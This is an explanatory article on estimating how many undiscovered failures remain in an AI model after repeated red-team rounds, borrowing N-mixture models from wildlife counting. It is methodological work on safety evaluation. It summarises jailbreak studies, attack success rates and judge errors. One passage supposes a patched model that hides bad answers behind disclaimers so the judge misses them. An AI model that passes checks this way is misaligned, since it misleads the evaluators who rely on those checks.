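# Estimating how many failures remain in an AI model from repeated red-team rounds when the model changes between rounds

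## What is counted: failures, rounds and an unchanged model

Red teaming means attacking an AI model to find out how it misbehaves. The testers, who may be hired experts, crowdworkers or other AI models, send prompts meant to draw out what the developer wants to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon or somebody's private data, and log what worked. According to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), in most exercises on generative AI an organiser gathers a group, gives it access to the system, invites it to provoke bad behaviour, and then analyses the results to reduce that behaviour and to test future models. The developer often then patches the model, by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) or by adding a filter, and hands the new version back to the testers for another round. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined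 six public cases and found that some developers ran a single round, while others used the first results to decide where to test next.

At the end of a campaign, the developer knows how many failures the testers found but not how many they missed, which matters more for deciding whether to release the model. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, because surveyors overlook some of them. Since 2004 they have been able to estimate the number overlooked from repeated counts at many places, using a family of statistical methods called N-mixture models. The original version assumes closure, meaning that the population stays the same between visits. Red teaming deliberately breaks this assumption, because the purpose of finding a failure is to remove it before the next round. How much this harms the estimate depends on what changed.

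### The number found and the number present

In an invented example, a model's test space has 50 categories, each combining a harm type with a language, such as medical advice in Portuguese. Each category holds 4 latent failures on average, which makes 200 in all. A latent failure is a distinct way a given version of the model misbehaves, whether or not anyone has found it. A round is one sweep over all 50 categories with a stated effort, and it has a 0.3 chance of finding any given failure that is present. The usual symbols are R for the number of categories (50), λ for the mean abundance (4) and p for the detection probability (0.3).

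The first round then finds about 60 failures and misses about 140. These are expected values, and a real round would find somewhat more or fewer. The round has a 0.7⁴, or 0.24, probability of finding nothing in a category with exactly four failures, so a zero in the log is weak evidence that a category is empty. If the developer leaves the model unchanged and the testers repeat the round from scratch, they again find about 60 failures, but about 18 of those are repeats. After two rounds, the list has about 102 failures, and about 98 are still missing.

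A red-team campaign can miss many failures if it uses only one attack setting. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two families of attack on the open model Mistral-7B with 100 harmful prompts. In the first family, the best single setting succeeded on 69% of the prompts, and all the settings together succeeded on 88%. In the second, the figures were 81% and 100%. In each family, a tester who used only the best setting would have missed 19 prompts on which another setting succeeded.

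The number of failures found depends on the skill of the search as well as its breadth. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attack recipes that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in some domain. A thousand random recipes yielded 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while 500 recipes put together by an experienced red-teamer yielded 385 and 231. However, the 385 are not all separate weaknesses; the expert's recipes did well in the same domains as the random ones. The team concluded that expertise improves attacks on known weak points more than it uncovers new ones.

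Two other models in the same tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, yielded no universal jailbreak, though Timm and colleagues add that this "does not guarantee security". The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how rare the failure is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers how much a test of 520 prompts that produces no harm should change the view of someone undecided between two harm rates, one double the other. The odds on the higher rate fall only to 0.77 of what they were if the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, but to about one-fourteenth if they are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200.

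### Three readings of a falling count

Suppose the second round runs on a patched version of the invented model and finds 42 failures where the first found 60. Splitting the detection probability into parts helps show what this drop could mean. A round finds a failure if a tester reaches the right region (say a chance of 0.5), the model misbehaves on that occasion (0.8) and the human or automated judge recognises the output as a failure (0.75). Multiplying these gives a detection probability of 0.3.

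The two totals are consistent with at least three explanations. The patch may have removed all 60 known failures and added none, which leaves 140, and 0.3 of 140 is 42. Or all 200 failures may remain, but the testers had less time, so their chance of reaching a failure fell from 0.5 to 0.35. Then p is 0.21, and 0.21 of 200 is also 42. Or the patch may have fixed nothing but led the model to wrap its bad answers in disclaimers, so that the judge now mistakes many of them for refusals. If the share of bad answers the judge recognizes drops from 0.75 to 0.525, p is again 0.21 and the count is 42.

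The leaderboard has a real drop of this kind. Expert-guided testing found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the other four domains stayed level or got worse. Both versions were tested with the same recipes, so weaker testing is an unlikely explanation. A new safeguard for biology is a natural one. But a recipe whose success rate fell from 80% of requests to 70% would no longer be counted, because the threshold is 75%, even though most of the behaviour would remain. Timm and colleagues also measured their automated judge's errors on Grok 4.3 but not on Grok 4.5, so the judge could be missing more on the newer model.

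### Animals and failures

The statistics that might separate these readings come from ecology. *A review of N-mixture models* (Madsen and Royle, 2023) traces these models to surveys in which observers miss some animals and cannot use capture-recapture, the older method of marking the animals caught on one occasion and counting how many reappear in the next catch. An observer who only counts animals does not know whether a wren seen on Tuesday is the same one seen on Monday. A 2011 extension allowed the population to change during the study.

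| Ecology | Red teaming | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Category | One of R parts of the test space, fixed in advance |
| Visit | Round | One sweep over all categories with a stated effort |
| Individual | Latent failure | A distinct way in which a given model version misbehaves |
| Detection probability, p | The same | The chance that one round finds a given failure that is present |
| Mean abundance, λ | The same | The average number of latent failures per category |
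| Closed population | Unchanged model | The same failures are present in every round analysed together |

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published use of N-mixture models on red-team data. The nearest work uses other estimators or counts other things. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applies capture-recapture to incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions, and cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that uses the method to judge how complete a security audit by language models is. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies estimators of unseen species to measure how much of a machine-learning system's working conditions its data cover. The estimators have been used in ecology, but their application to red teaming, including every figure for the 50-category model, is a derivation that nobody has yet checked against real rounds.

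The comparison with bird surveys is loose in several places, and one difference helps the red team. A failure comes with the prompt that produced it, so a tester can run that prompt again on the same version of the model or a later one. This is called replay, and it lets the tester track individual failures, which a bird surveyor cannot do with unmarked birds. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) draws the same distinction for inspectors looking for defects. Its estimators are for cases where nobody knows which defects two inspectors both found, and it notes that capture-recapture should give a more precise answer when this is known.

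Marks help only if records are matched correctly. Theodoro tested this with simulated losses from logs whose full contents he knew. When he matched records by an exact identifier, his 95% intervals contained the true number in about 95% of trials in both test environments. When he matched them by what the action did, coverage fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other, because different actions with the same effect looked like one. Red-team transcripts are harder to match because two testers who reach the same failure through different wording leave no common identifier, so somebody has to decide whether the records belong together.

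Model outputs are also random, so it is a matter of definition whether a failure is "present" in the way a wren is present in a wood. A prompt may draw a bad answer on only one run in a hundred. Counting every failure that ever happens does not work, because the total then grows with the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a prompt with a 1% chance of success has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 samples. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* builds a forecasting method on the fact that each prompt has its own success probability and the measured success rate rises with the number of attempts.

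A workable definition of a failure needs a threshold, such as a bad answer in at least k of m reruns. With k = 3 and m = 10, a prompt that draws a bad answer 40% of the time is counted as a failure with probability 0.83, and one that does so 10% of the time with probability 0.07. At an intermediate rate of 30%, the probability is 0.62, so two separate checks of the same unchanged model would disagree nearly half the time. An analyst could not distinguish this disagreement from a failure that appeared or disappeared between rounds. More reruns narrow the range of rates where this happens but do not eliminate it.

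### From a log to a table of counts

The input to an N-mixture model is a table with one row per category and one column per round. To build this table from its transcripts, a red team has to make several decisions, the first of which is when to count two transcripts as the same failure.

In software testing, removing duplicates can greatly reduce the number of failures counted. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models searched for bugs in Windows. In one, removing duplicates across runs reduced 324 findings that still crashed a current build to 125 distinct defects. In another, 110 findings from different models were reduced to 70. Duplicates are harder to identify among an AI model's failures, because two failures can't be traced to the same lines of code, as two crashes often can.

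One category of the invented model might contain four failures: the model recommends an unsafe dose to a user who claims to be a nurse, recommends one to a user who claims to be a doctor, invents a drug interaction, and tells a patient to stop taking a prescribed medicine. An analyst could reasonably merge the first two as "accepts false credentials". If every category has four failures and one such pair, merging reduces the total from 200 to 150. A round finds a merged failure whenever it finds either half, with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so the expected number of failures found in a round falls only from 60 to 55.5. Another analyst might split each of the 200 failures into two variants, for a total of 400. If a round finds each variant with probability of about 0.16, it still has about a 0.3 chance of finding at least one of the two.

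| Rule | Failures in all | Average p | Expected count in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each failure in two | 400 | 0.16 | 65 |
| As defined | 200 | 0.30 | 60 |
| Merge one pair per category | 150 | 0.37 | 56 |

Depending on the counting rule, the number of failures present ranges from 150 to 400, while the number found changes by a few. This calculation assumes that a round finds each variant independently. None of these rules is the true one, and any estimate of remaining failures depends on the rule used. If a team changes its rule between rounds, the population it is estimating will change even if the model does not.

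Some projects state plainly how they count failures. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for flaws in mobile apps, a test configuration counts once if either of its two attempts triggers the flaw, and a vulnerability counts once no matter how many configurations reach it. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses an algorithm to sort a model's errors into clusters and treats each cluster as a type of failure. Across the models it tested, the number of clusters correlated strongly with the error rate (0.864). *ProbeLLM* interprets this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. It could also mean that the algorithm produces more clusters when there are more errors to sort, which would be a defect in a count of distinct failures.

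The categories need to be set before the first round. If testers name them afterwards, the list will include only categories where they found failures and will omit the zeros, which are also informative. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, contrasts unstructured red teaming, in which testers get a broad instruction to make the model misbehave, with structured red teaming, in which they get assigned categories and a standard scoring guide. Only structured red teaming produces a table, and the leaderboard's set of technical requests is a good template for one. It has five domains, six subdomains in each, and the same number of requests in every subdomain.

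A fixed grid is of little use if testers spend their time on only a few of its categories. Feffer and colleagues report that crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to risk areas where harmful outputs were easy to produce, and that harder areas may have gone untested. The table should mark a category nobody tried as missing, not as zero. Effort also has to be equal between rounds. If testers make twice as many independent attempts in the second round, p rises from 0.3 to 0.51 and the count on an unchanged model rises from 60 to 102.

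It is hard to establish that two rounds involved equal effort. For the public attack programme described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers had to estimate the hours people spent. They divided the activity record into stretches of time, multiplied the number of active stretches by an average duration, and calibrated that duration against a survey in which participants may have overstated their hours. Hours also don't measure skill, as the gap between 63 and 385 jailbreaks shows. Automated rounds are easier to match. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tries attack strategies one after another up to a fixed limit and records which one first succeeds, which gives a curve of failures found against the number of strategies tried. With such a record, an analyst can cut a longer round off at the length of a shorter one and compare the two fairly.

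### Who decides that an output is a failure

Most red-team papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempted goals on which a judge, often another language model, rates the attack successful. This rate differs from the number of distinct failures, since one failure can account for a thousand successes. But both depend on the judge's verdicts, which research published in 2025 and 2026 has heavily criticized.

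Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two success rates are comparable at all. They require that the two studies aim at the same underlying quantity and that each measures it validly. One published comparison that they take apart gave a new method 0.89 and a rival 0.31. The new method had 392 responses per prompt to choose from, and the rival had one. Even with matched designs the judge can create a difference. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

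TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both have α = 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One system comes out at 0.46 and the other at 0.60, because the judge's mistakes run in different directions. Two versions of one model, before and after a patch, are two systems in this sense.

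Judges disagree widely about which attacks succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 23 of which did not define harm. They then ran eight judges from that literature on the same 1,040 responses, drawn from two models under one attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges rejected 918 of the responses and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had labelled as successes. Changing the cutoff on one judge's five-point scale moved the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Two judges disagreed about which model was weaker, while the human labels showed little difference between the models. Those labels came from a single person, so they are more a reference point than ground truth.

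*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language-model judges do only slightly better than chance on the outputs of attacked models and inflate success rates. That cannot be true of every set-up, because Timm and colleagues found that their three-part automated judge agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 examples. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

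False alarms distort a count of failures much more than misses do. A judge that misses a steady quarter of the failures it sees only lowers p, which the statistical model estimates anyway, but no parameter accounts for false alarms. Suppose a round of the invented campaign makes 5,000 attempts and 80 of them produce a real failure, each a different one. The judge recognises 60. If it also flags 2.3% of the 4,920 harmless outputs, the log gains 113 failures that do not exist, nearly twice the 60 real ones it records. Flagged cases therefore need to be confirmed. *AdversaBench* (2026) puts each candidate before three judges, with a fourth to break ties. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has experts audit a sample and also checks whether each vulnerability can be triggered again in independent trials. Rerunning alone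 would not be enough, because a judge that misreads a harmless answer once will probably misread it again.

A red team has to settle most of this before it starts. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that bad comparisons often can't be fixed afterwards unless the experimenters logged their data in detail, and they ran their own experiments because existing logs were not enough. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to state their criterion of harm and to report the judge's prompt, version and cutoff. To count failures, a team also needs to record the model version, the result of every rerun and the effort spent in each category, including those where it found nothing.

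## Estimating the total from counts when the model does not change

Estimating the total number of failures from a red team's table of counts is simplest for a frozen version, meaning a model whose weights, system prompt, filters and tools stay the same through all the rounds. The counts in a category then vary only because each round finds some failures and misses others.

### Two unknowns instead of fifty-one

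In principle, an analyst can estimate the number of failures in one category from repeated counts of that category. If the category holds N failures and each round finds each failure with probability p, the counts have mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the mean gives 1 − p, and dividing the mean by p then gives N. Royle (2004), in *N-Mixture Models for Estimating Population Size from Spatially Replicated Counts*, points out that such estimates can be very unstable when p is low. For the whole grid, the analyst would also have to estimate 51 numbers (an N for each of the 50 categories and the shared p) from two or three small counts per category.

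Royle developed his method for bird surveys at the US Fish and Wildlife Service. He replaced the separate Ns with a probability distribution, which gives an N-mixture model of two lines:

Nᵢ ~ Poisson(λ)

nᵢₜ ~ Binomial(Nᵢ, p)

In the upper line, the number of failures in category i, Nᵢ, is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. This distribution applies if failures land in categories independently and are equally likely to land in any category. In the lower line, the count in category i and round t is the number of those Nᵢ failures that the round finds, each with probability p. Only λ and p need to be estimated.

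Nᵢ is not observed, so the calculation sums over every value it could have. If one round found two failures in a category and the next found one, the category must contain at least two. If it contains exactly two and p is 0.3, those counts have probability 0.09 × 0.42, or 0.038. A Poisson distribution with mean 4 produces exactly two failures with probability 0.147, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0055. The same product is 0.0163 for three failures, 0.0213 for four and 0.0174 for five, after which it shrinks towards zero. The products sum to 0.078, which is the probability of these two counts if λ is 4 and p is 0.3.

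Multiplying such sums over all the categories gives the likelihood:

L(λ, p) = ∏ᵢ Σ_N { Poisson(N; λ) × ∏ₜ Binomial(nᵢₜ; N, p) }

The sum starts at the largest count in row i. It should run to infinity, but a computer has to stop at some bound K, which Royle set to 200 for his bird data. His estimates stayed the same for any K above about 20. The computer tries different pairs of λ and p and keeps the pair with the highest likelihood, written λ̂ and p̂. The estimated total is R × λ̂, the number of categories times the estimated average.

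### Where the information comes from

A single round cannot separate λ from p. A mean count of 1.2 per category fits an average of 4 failures per category with a 0.3 chance of detecting each one as well as it fits 12 failures with a 0.1 chance. A second round helps because the correlation between the two rounds' counts across categories depends on p. When p is high, a category with many failures has high counts both times, but when p is very low, the counts are mostly luck and barely correlate.

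Dennis (2015), in *Development of statistical methods for monitoring insect abundance*, works this out by sorting the individuals at a site into groups. For a red team, the groups are the failures that only round one found (X₁), those that only round two found (X₂) and those that both found (X₁₂). The counts are then X₁ + X₁₂ and X₂ + X₁₂. In the Poisson case the three groups vary independently, so the counts rise and fall together only through the failures they share. The covariance between the rounds, which measures how strongly the counts rise and fall together across categories, is therefore the average size of the shared group:

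mean count = λp

covariance = λp²

Dividing the covariance by the mean gives p, and dividing the squared mean by the covariance gives λ. In the running example the mean is 1.2 and the covariance is 0.36. So p is 0.36/1.2 = 0.3, λ is 1.44/0.36 = 4, and the total is 200.

| λ | p | Total failures | Mean count | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 200 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
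| 12 | 0.1 | 600 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 120 | 0.01 | 6,000 | 1.2 | 0.012 |

The lower rows show a weakness of the method. As the covariance approaches zero, a small change in it moves the total by thousands.

These formulas work only if the red team logs every failure it finds in each round, including those already on the list. Bug trackers usually discard duplicates. If a team did the same and logged only new failures in the second round, the two counts would have no failures in common, the expected covariance would be exactly zero, and the estimated total would be infinite. The testers also need to search without relying on the first round's log. Otherwise, the rounds overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

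Equal effort matters less than the single p suggests. If the rounds have different detection probabilities p₁ and p₂, the covariance is λp₁p₂, and λ is the product of the two means divided by the covariance. Suppose the second round makes twice as many attempts, which raises its p to 0.51. The means are 1.2 and 2.04, the covariance is 0.612, and λ is again 4. This works only if the extra effort raises p equally in every category.

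### Accuracy when the assumptions hold

Royle tested the estimator on simulated surveys with 20 or 50 sites, an average of 2 or 5 animals per site, and detection probabilities of 0.25 or 0.50. Each survey had five visits, and he generated 10,000 data sets for each combination.

| Sites | λ | p | True total (average) | Mean estimate | Median estimate | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
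| 20 | 2 | 0.25 | 40 | 48.6 | 40.8 | 89% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.50 | 40 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.25 | 100 | 106.9 | 100.3 | 91% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.50 | 100 | 100.6 | 99.8 | 99% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 100 | 118.2 | 101.0 | 86% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.50 | 100 | 102.6 | 99.8 | 93% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.25 | 250 | 263.7 | 251.2 | 88% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.50 | 250 | 252.2 | 249.6 | 93% |

The median estimate is close to the true total in every row, but the mean is too high, especially when p is 0.25 and there are only 20 sites, because a minority of data sets produce estimates far above the truth. At p = 0.25, the intervals are also too narrow or badly placed, and they miss the true total in 9% to 14% of data sets instead of the nominal 5%.

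The 50-category example, with λ = 4 and p = 0.3, is closest to the row with 50 sites, λ = 5 and p = 0.25. Half the estimates in that row fell between 217 and 297, and the true total was 250. That accuracy is useful to a red team that has no other estimate of how much it missed. But Royle drew his data from the same Poisson and binomial distributions that the estimator assumes, so these are results under ideal conditions.

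If a red team borrows a plausible value of p from an earlier campaign instead of estimating it, its estimate of the total can be far off. Royle compared his method with a 1985 estimator by Carroll and Lombard that works roughly this way, in which the analyst states in advance how likely each value of p is. With 20 sites, λ = 2 and p = 0.25, its estimates averaged 19.8 when the true total was 40, and its intervals contained the true total 18% of the time. On real counts of a warbler, the American redstart, its estimate ranged from 79 to 161 birds depending on the analyst's prior beliefs about p. Royle's own estimate was 140.5, with a standard error of 26.4.

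### What remains in one category

R × λ̂ estimates the total number of failures in the whole grid. Royle estimates the number in a single category by applying Bayes' theorem to the products that make up the likelihood. The probability that a category holds k failures is the product for k divided by the sum of all the products. In the category with counts of two and one, the product for four failures was 0.0213 and the sum was 0.078, so the probability of exactly four failures is 27%. The probability is 7% for two failures, 21% for three and 22% for five, and the mean number of failures is about 4.5.

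Before any testing, the chance that a category contains no failures is 2%. If both rounds find nothing in it, the chance rises to 14%, so the category probably still contains failures. These probabilities treat λ̂ and p̂ as exact. For small samples, Royle suggests a fully Bayesian analysis, which accounts for the uncertainty in both.

Under the Poisson assumption, the expected number of unfound failures is the same in every category, whatever the counts, because the failures that testers miss are independent of those they find. After T rounds this number is λ(1 − p)ᵀ, which is 1.96 per category here, or 98 in all. In the category with counts of two and one, for example, the testers have found either two or three distinct failures, depending on whether the second round's find was a repeat. The average over both possibilities is 2.5, which leaves about 2 unfound. The category with two zeros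 also has about 2 unfound.

The Poisson distribution assumes that no category is more prone to failure than another, which few red-teamers would believe. If a model has failed in eight different ways on medical advice in Portuguese and in none on tax advice in English, they would naturally guess that more failures remain in the Portuguese category. That inference is invalid under the Poisson assumption.

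### When some categories are worse than others

The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which lets each category have its own expected number of failures. These expected numbers vary around λ, and they vary more when an extra parameter, α, is smaller. As α grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson.

With λ = 4, p = 0.3 and α = 2, which makes the categories fairly unequal, a category where two rounds found nothing has about 1 failure left, and one where they found six distinct failures has about 3.9. Estimates that differ in this way are much more useful for deciding where to test next. They are probably also closer to the truth, since safety training is likely to cover some languages and harm types better than others.

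The choice of distribution also affects the estimated total, sometimes by a lot. When categories have unequal expected numbers of failures, the covariance becomes λp²(1 + λ/α), because counts from different rounds covary both when the rounds find the same failures and when some categories have more failures than others. The same mean and covariance then imply a lower p and a higher total than under the Poisson. For example, a negative binomial with a mean of 12 failures per category, p = 0.1 and α = 6 gives a mean count of 1.2 and a covariance of 0.36, the same as in the running example, but it implies 600 failures where the Poisson implies 200.

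The two cases differ in how much a category's counts vary between rounds. The average variance within a category is λp(1 − p), which is 0.84 in the Poisson case and 1.08 in the other. With 50 categories and two rounds, the standard error of that variance is about 0.19, so 200 failures can barely be distinguished from 600. After five rounds, the standard error is about 0.11, and the difference starts to become detectable.

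Royle encountered this problem in bird survey data. One observer had counted six species at 50 stops along a survey route on ten days in June 1991, when breeding birds keep to their territories and the population is reasonably closed. Royle fitted both distributions to the counts for each species, and the table below shows four of the six. The last column shows how much the negative binomial improves the fit, measured as the drop in minus twice the log-likelihood. By the usual test, this drop should exceed about 3.8 before an analyst prefers the negative binomial.

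| Species | Poisson: birds per stop | p | Negative binomial: birds per stop | p | Improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood thrush | 1.76 | 0.262 | 1.90 | 0.243 | 0.7 |
| Ovenbird | 2.12 | 0.317 | 2.63 | 0.254 | 6.8 |
| American redstart | 2.81 | 0.108 | 7.21 | 0.042 | 2.1 |
| Hermit thrush | 0.61 | 0.075 | 7.06 | 0.007 | 1.1 |

The choice of distribution makes little difference for the wood thrush and the ovenbird, which the observer detected fairly often. For the hermit thrush, it changes the estimate from 0.61 birds per stop to 7.06, or from about 30 birds on the whole route to about 350. The observer never counted more than four on any day. Both distributions fit those counts almost equally well, and the test mildly favours the Poisson.

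Royle found seven hermit thrushes per stop implausible and suspected that neither distribution described the species properly. He suggested forest cover as a missing explanation, since the hermit thrush is a forest bird. The N-mixture model can account for known features of a site by letting λ depend on them, and a red team could do the same with, say, the amount of training data in each language. But Royle could reject the high figure only because ornithologists know roughly how many thrushes live around a roadside stop, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how many distinct ways a language model can give unsafe medical advice.

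### Infinite estimates

Sometimes the estimate of λ is infinite. Suppose two rounds cover only five categories. Round one finds 2, 0, 1, 3 and 0 failures, and round two finds 0, 1, 2, 1 and 2. Both rounds average 1.2 failures per category. The product of the two counts in each category averages 1.0, which is less than the squared mean of 1.44, so the covariance is −0.44. Categories with more failures in one round tend to have fewer in the other, and no positive p would produce a negative covariance on average. The likelihood is therefore highest when p is zero. Since λp must still equal the mean count, λ has to be infinite.

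*Computational Aspects of N-Mixture Models* (Dennis, Morgan and Ridout, 2014) shows that this is common when p is low and there are few visits. In its simulated surveys of 20 sites, the covariance was negative in almost exactly the cases where the estimate exceeded 500 animals per site.

| λ | p | 2 visits | 3 visits | 4 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 51% | 35% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 23% | 9% | 3% |
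| 5 | 0.10 | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 18% | 7% | 4% |

An analyst may not notice the breakdown, because software rarely prints "infinity". The search stops at an arbitrary point where the likelihood has become flat. The largest estimate in these simulations was 1.36 × 10¹³ animals per site, for a true average of 5. That is obviously wrong, but the bound K can produce a more misleading estimate, because it keeps λ̂ below K and so turns an infinite estimate into a large finite one. Dennis reports that the default bound was 200 in one popular program and the highest count plus 100 in another. For 50 categories, a bound of 200 could yield a total of several thousand failures due only to the default setting.

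Dennis and her colleagues propose a check that takes a minute on a spreadsheet. For two rounds, it is the calculation from the five-category example:

check = average of (n₁ × n₂) − (average count)²

With three or more rounds, the analyst averages the products over every pair of rounds. If the average is zero or negative, the Poisson estimate is infinite and the analyst can estimate only the product λp. This has been proved for two rounds, but only simulations support it for three or more.

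The negative binomial also requires the mean count to exceed the average variance between rounds within a category. Even with both conditions, the warning is less reliable. In simulations, the estimate was effectively infinite in about 92% of cases where the data failed both conditions, but also in about 8.5% of cases where the data passed both.

The choice of distribution can determine whether the estimate is finite, as in a survey of Hermann's tortoise in south-eastern France that visited 118 sites three times each. *N-mixture models* (Dennis, Morgan and Ridout, 2014), a talk on the same research, gives a stable Poisson estimate of 4.70 tortoises per site, with a detection probability of 0.28. The negative binomial fits the counts much better, but its estimate is infinite. The covariance between visits was 1.05, nearly three times the 0.37 that the Poisson estimates imply. Tortoises therefore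 probably cluster at some sites, which may explain why the two models differ. Choosing between them means accepting either a finite estimate from a distribution that fits badly or no usable estimate from one that fits well. A third model, a Poisson with extra empty sites, gave a finite estimate and fell between the two in fit.

### Software

None of this requires new code, because the *pcount* function in the free R package *unmarked*, documented by Fiske and Chandler, fits Royle's estimator. It offers a Poisson, a negative binomial or a zero-inflated Poisson distribution, the last of which allows for extra empty categories. It accepts a separate p for each round and can report estimates for single categories as well as the total. According to its manual, K should be high enough not to affect the estimates, so a careful analyst fits the model at several values of K and compares the results.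 For five rounds or fewer, the tortoise team recommends an equivalent formula that needs no K.

Bayesian alternatives include the R packages *spAbundance* (2023) and R-INLA. *spAbundance* allows a different number of visits at each site, as long as some sites have more than one. Meehan, Michel and Rue (2018), in *Estimating Animal Abundance with N-Mixture Models Using the R-INLA Package for R*, found R-INLA to be 10 times faster than *unmarked* and 500 times faster than JAGS, a general Bayesian program. But R-INLA cannot use information that differs between visits to the same site, such as the effort spent in each round, which makes it a poor choice for most red teams. Speed matters little for 50 categories with small counts, but it could matter for automated campaigns that find hundreds of failures per category, since Madsen and Royle warn that the likelihood becomes infeasible to compute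 when counts are large.

### How many rounds and categories

In the running example, standard large-sample formulas estimate how much the covariance would vary by chance. The table gives the total an analyst would calculate if the covariance were one standard error too high or too low, with the mean count held at 1.2.

| Rounds | Covariance ± standard error | Total if covariance is high | Total if covariance is low | Failures no round has found |
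|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 ± 0.20 | 129 | 440 | 98 |
| 3 | 0.36 ± 0.15 | 142 | 339 | 69 |
| 5 | 0.36 ± 0.12 | 151 | 296 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.36 ± 0.10 | 158 | 273 | 6 |

The full likelihood does somewhat better, because it also uses the variation within categories. In Royle's most similar setting, the typical error of his estimates was 65, while the covariance formula alone would have a standard error of about 84. Two rounds are still too few, because they could leave a team unsure whether it has found most of the failures or less than a quarter of them. A third round helps a lot, and later rounds help less.

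More categories also help. Royle's typical error at λ = 5 and p = 0.25 was 61% of the true total with 20 sites and 26% with 50. A red team can get part of this benefit by dividing its test space more finely. If it splits each of the 50 categories in two, giving 100 categories with an average of 2 failures each, two rounds measure the covariance about as precisely, relative to its size, as three rounds did with 50 categories. This assumes that failures fall into the two halves independently. Splitting "Spanish" into "Spanish from Spain" and "Spanish from Mexico" would add little, because a weakness in one would usually be a weakness in the other.

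The detection probability, p, matters most, and the team does not know it in advance. If p is 0.3, about 3% of two-round campaigns on 50 categories would have a negative covariance and so no finite estimate. If p is 0.1, roughly 30% would, falling to around 7% with five rounds. A team that suspects its p is low can make each round more thorough or add rounds. Dennis and her colleagues advise visiting every site more than twice and suggest exploring designs with extra visits to only some sites. A red team could similarly run two rounds on all 50 categories and three more on 20 of them, chosen at random so that they represent the rest. The developer would have to leave known failures unpatched throughout the extra rounds.

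## How changes between rounds distort the estimated total

When a developer patches a model between rounds, an estimator that assumes the model stayed the same usually overestimates the total, and the error grows as the patches get better. In the running example, patches that remove 48 of the 200 failures raise the expected estimate to 774, and patches that remove all 60 known failures make it infinite.

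### Why fewer repeats produce a higher estimate

For a frozen version, the covariance between two rounds is the average number of failures per category that both rounds find. This stays true when the model changes, as long as the number of failures in a category follows a Poisson distribution and each failure appears, disappears and comes to light independently of the others. The failures that only one round finds then add nothing to the covariance, so:

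covariance = λ × (chance that both rounds find a given failure)

If the model is frozen, that chance is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If the model changes, the failure also has to survive the change. With λ as the average number of failures per category before the change, this gives:

covariance = λp² × (chance that a failure found in round one is still present in round two)

The N-mixture model has no parameter for survival, so a failure that disappears between rounds affects the estimate in the same way as one that testers overlooked. Dividing the covariance by the mean count gives p only if every failure found in round one is still there. Otherwise the result is too low, and dividing the mean count by it overestimates λ.

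When a change to the model replaces some failures with new ones, the two rounds have fewer failures in common, which raises the estimated total. If two rounds on a frozen version each find about 60 failures and have 18 in common, the estimated total is 60 × 60/18 = 200. If fine-tuning between the rounds replaces 30% of the failures with new ones, the second round still finds about 60, but only 12.6 of them are repeats. The estimate rises to 60 × 60/12.6 ≈ 286, even though the number of failures is the same. A table of counts does not identify the repeats, but the covariance of the counts can be used to estimate the number of repeats in each category.

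### Shared and round-specific failures

Huynh and Hwang (2023), in *N_c-mixture occupancy model*, give this argument a general form. They split the number of individuals at site i on visit j into two parts:

Nᵢⱼ = Kᵢ + Mᵢⱼ

In red-team terms, Kᵢ is the number of failures in category i that are present in every round, and Mᵢⱼ is the number present only in round j. Both follow Poisson distributions, Kᵢ with mean cλ and Mᵢⱼ with mean (1 − c)λ, so each round has λ failures per category on average. The shared fraction, c, ranges from 0, when every round has a new set of failures, to 1, when the model does not change between rounds.

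Only the shared failures can turn up in two rounds. For counts, this means:

mean count = λp

covariance = cλp²

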